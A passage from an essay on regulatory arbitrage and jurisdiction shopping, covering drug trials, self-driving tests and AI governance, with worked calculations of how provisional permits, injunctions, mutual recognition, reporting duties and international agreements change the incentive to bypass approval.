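Jurisdiction shopping has respectable defenders. If one country takes two years to do what another does safely in two months, the comparison makes the slower country look bad and puts pressure on it to speed up. The FDA's pilot for faster first trials is partly a response to such pressure.

Americans often make this point with a phrase associated with the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1932 described a state as a laboratory that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The case was about an approval regime in Oklahoma, which required a licence to make and sell ice. A businessman, Liebmann, built a plant without one, and a licensed competitor sued him. The court struck the law down, but Brandeis dissented because he thought Oklahoma should be free to experiment with licensing.

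The condition "without risk to the rest of the country" matters because a state that hosts a polluting plant gets the jobs and the tax revenue, while some of the smoke blows across its border. The state therefore has a reason to set its standards too low. Southaven, Mississippi, is next to Memphis, whose residents don't vote in Mississippi. Australia is better placed to experiment with drug trials because its own residents are among the subjects, and its voters can punish a government that lets too many of them be harmed.

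Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use the term "benign fragmentation" for a world where countries keep different AI rules and tolerate some arbitrage between them. They think it can work when compliance costs are low, and it lets each country follow its own values. They also warn that companies can play governments off against each other until the rules serve the companies, and say technology firms have captured Ireland's privacy regulator in this way. Regulators could not learn which rules are safe from competition among captured regulators, because it would show only which regulator companies prefer.

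Suppose the host is honest. Its experience still helps a stricter country only if

time for the harm to appear + time to report it + time to act on it < time until the activity is entrenched in the stricter country.

In the Shanghai gene-editing trial, the harm appeared within seven days, but the public didn't hear about it for sixteen months. If an American hospital had started a similar trial a year after the girl's death, patients might have been receiving the treatment for four months before the news came out. If the FDA's seven-day reporting rule had applied to the Chinese trial, the agency would have known almost a year before the American trial began.

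The process worked better after a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The crash became public almost at once, and Pennsylvania soon began asking companies how they kept their test operators attentive. Pennsylvania could learn from what happened under Arizona's lax rules, but Herzberg had died in a test she never agreed to take part in.

Early evidence helps only if it is relevant to the regulator's decision. The FDA received the sintilimab trial before the drug was sold in the United States, but the trial compared it with a treatment that doctors there were replacing. The stricter authority must also still have the power to act. In Austin the fingerprint checks proved workable, but the Texas legislature overruled the city.

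In return for accepting foreign results, a strict country could therefore ask companies to register trials before the first patient enrolls, report deaths promptly and give inspectors access. Each of these would make the foreign evidence more useful and would place very little burden on an honest company.

### Remedies and the quantities they change

In the invented one-route example, bypassing a 24-month approval earned the applicant 18 million and cost 11 million, for a profit of 7 million. Each of the main remedies changes a different part of that calculation.

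A provisional permit lets an applicant operate on a limited scale while the authority finishes its review, which reduces what the applicant loses by waiting. Suppose the permit starts in month 6 and allows a fraction s of full operation until month 24. It is then worth 18s million, and a profit-seeking applicant prefers it to going around the approval only if

18s > 7,

or about 39% of full scale. That is a lot of exposure for something nobody has finished checking. If the authority also doubles the expected penalty to 10 million, the profit from going around falls to 2 million, and a permit for about 11% of full scale is enough. A cautious provisional permit therefore needs a serious penalty behind it.

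Companies can shop for provisional permission too. The EU AI Act calls for member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that some developers may choose the sandboxes they think are least strict. It adds that the interpretation of the Act used in a sandbox could conflict with the technical standards most companies will follow, so a developer might be assured that its system complies when other authorities disagree.

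Interim injunctions shorten the closing lag. If a court has a probability q of stopping the applicant after 3 months, and the authorities otherwise need the usual 18, expected earnings are

3q + 18(1 − q) = 18 − 15q million.

They fall below the cost of 11 million once q exceeds about 47%. The threat of an injunction can therefore deter an applicant even when plaintiffs lose half the time, as long as courts rule quickly.

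Harm often isn't corrected in time, as the NAACP's wait in Mississippi shows. Before ordering a company to stop operating, an American court normally considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether money could repair the harm, how much the order would hurt the company, and what the public interest requires. Each month of operation strengthens the company's case, because the order would affect more customers and employees. A deadline for deciding requests for such orders would help without favouring either side. It would also lead to some wrong orders, and a small company that had done nothing unlawful could go bankrupt before it won.

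Mutual recognition means accepting another country's approval in place of one's own. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, recommends it for core AI safety standards. Mutual recognition would shorten the total wait for companies that sell in many countries and help small firms most, because they can't afford lawyers for dozens of regimes.

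But if one weak authority's approval is valid everywhere, every applicant has a reason to apply there. European supervisors ran a similar risk when they relied on the Office of Thrift Supervision to oversee AIG. A country that recognises foreign approvals would need to check the foreign authority now and then, and be able to suspend recognition without years of negotiation.

Reporting duties shorten the time it takes to discover harm, without changing the approval process or the route around it. They would have helped most where companies or researchers had information that others lacked, as with the deaths in China, Uber's Greyball program and the early data on ride-hailing traffic. They would have done little about the conduits. Marwala would require developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test their models as a condition of market access. That would help enforce the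 duty, because a developer that kept no records would lose customers.

International agreements are meant to keep applicants from moving to an easier jurisdiction. A narrow agreement can achieve this, as Basel III does for extra capital requirements on cross-border loans. Lancieri and colleagues offer merger control as another precedent. Countries aligned their merger rules more closely because a single national veto could block a large international deal, although that cooperation has weakened as governments put industrial policy first.

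A general agreement to slow AI down would be much harder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which such agreements collapse because "any nation that cheats gains decisive economic advantages". The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence that agreements would collapse, and the size of the advantage would depend on how soon others noticed the cheating and whether they kept buying the cheating nation's products. Cheating will probably get harder to notice as training gets cheaper. Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. If that continued, a run costing $100 million today would cost around $10,000 in ten years.

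Some writers would not rely on controlling access to the technology at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and recommends spreading defences across society instead. Unlike the other remedies, such defences would reduce the damage when somebody gets around an approval, but they also take time to build.

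Despite his argument about havens, Shulman sees some hope for agreements. He thinks that if the great powers could limit their fear of each other's military growth, "you could see a significant slowdown". Lancieri and colleagues expect cooperation mainly within blocs of friendly countries. A bloc that included the largest markets could do a lot to regulate products sold to its own consumers, but it would have much less influence over an outside government or company that used a powerful model only for its own purposes.
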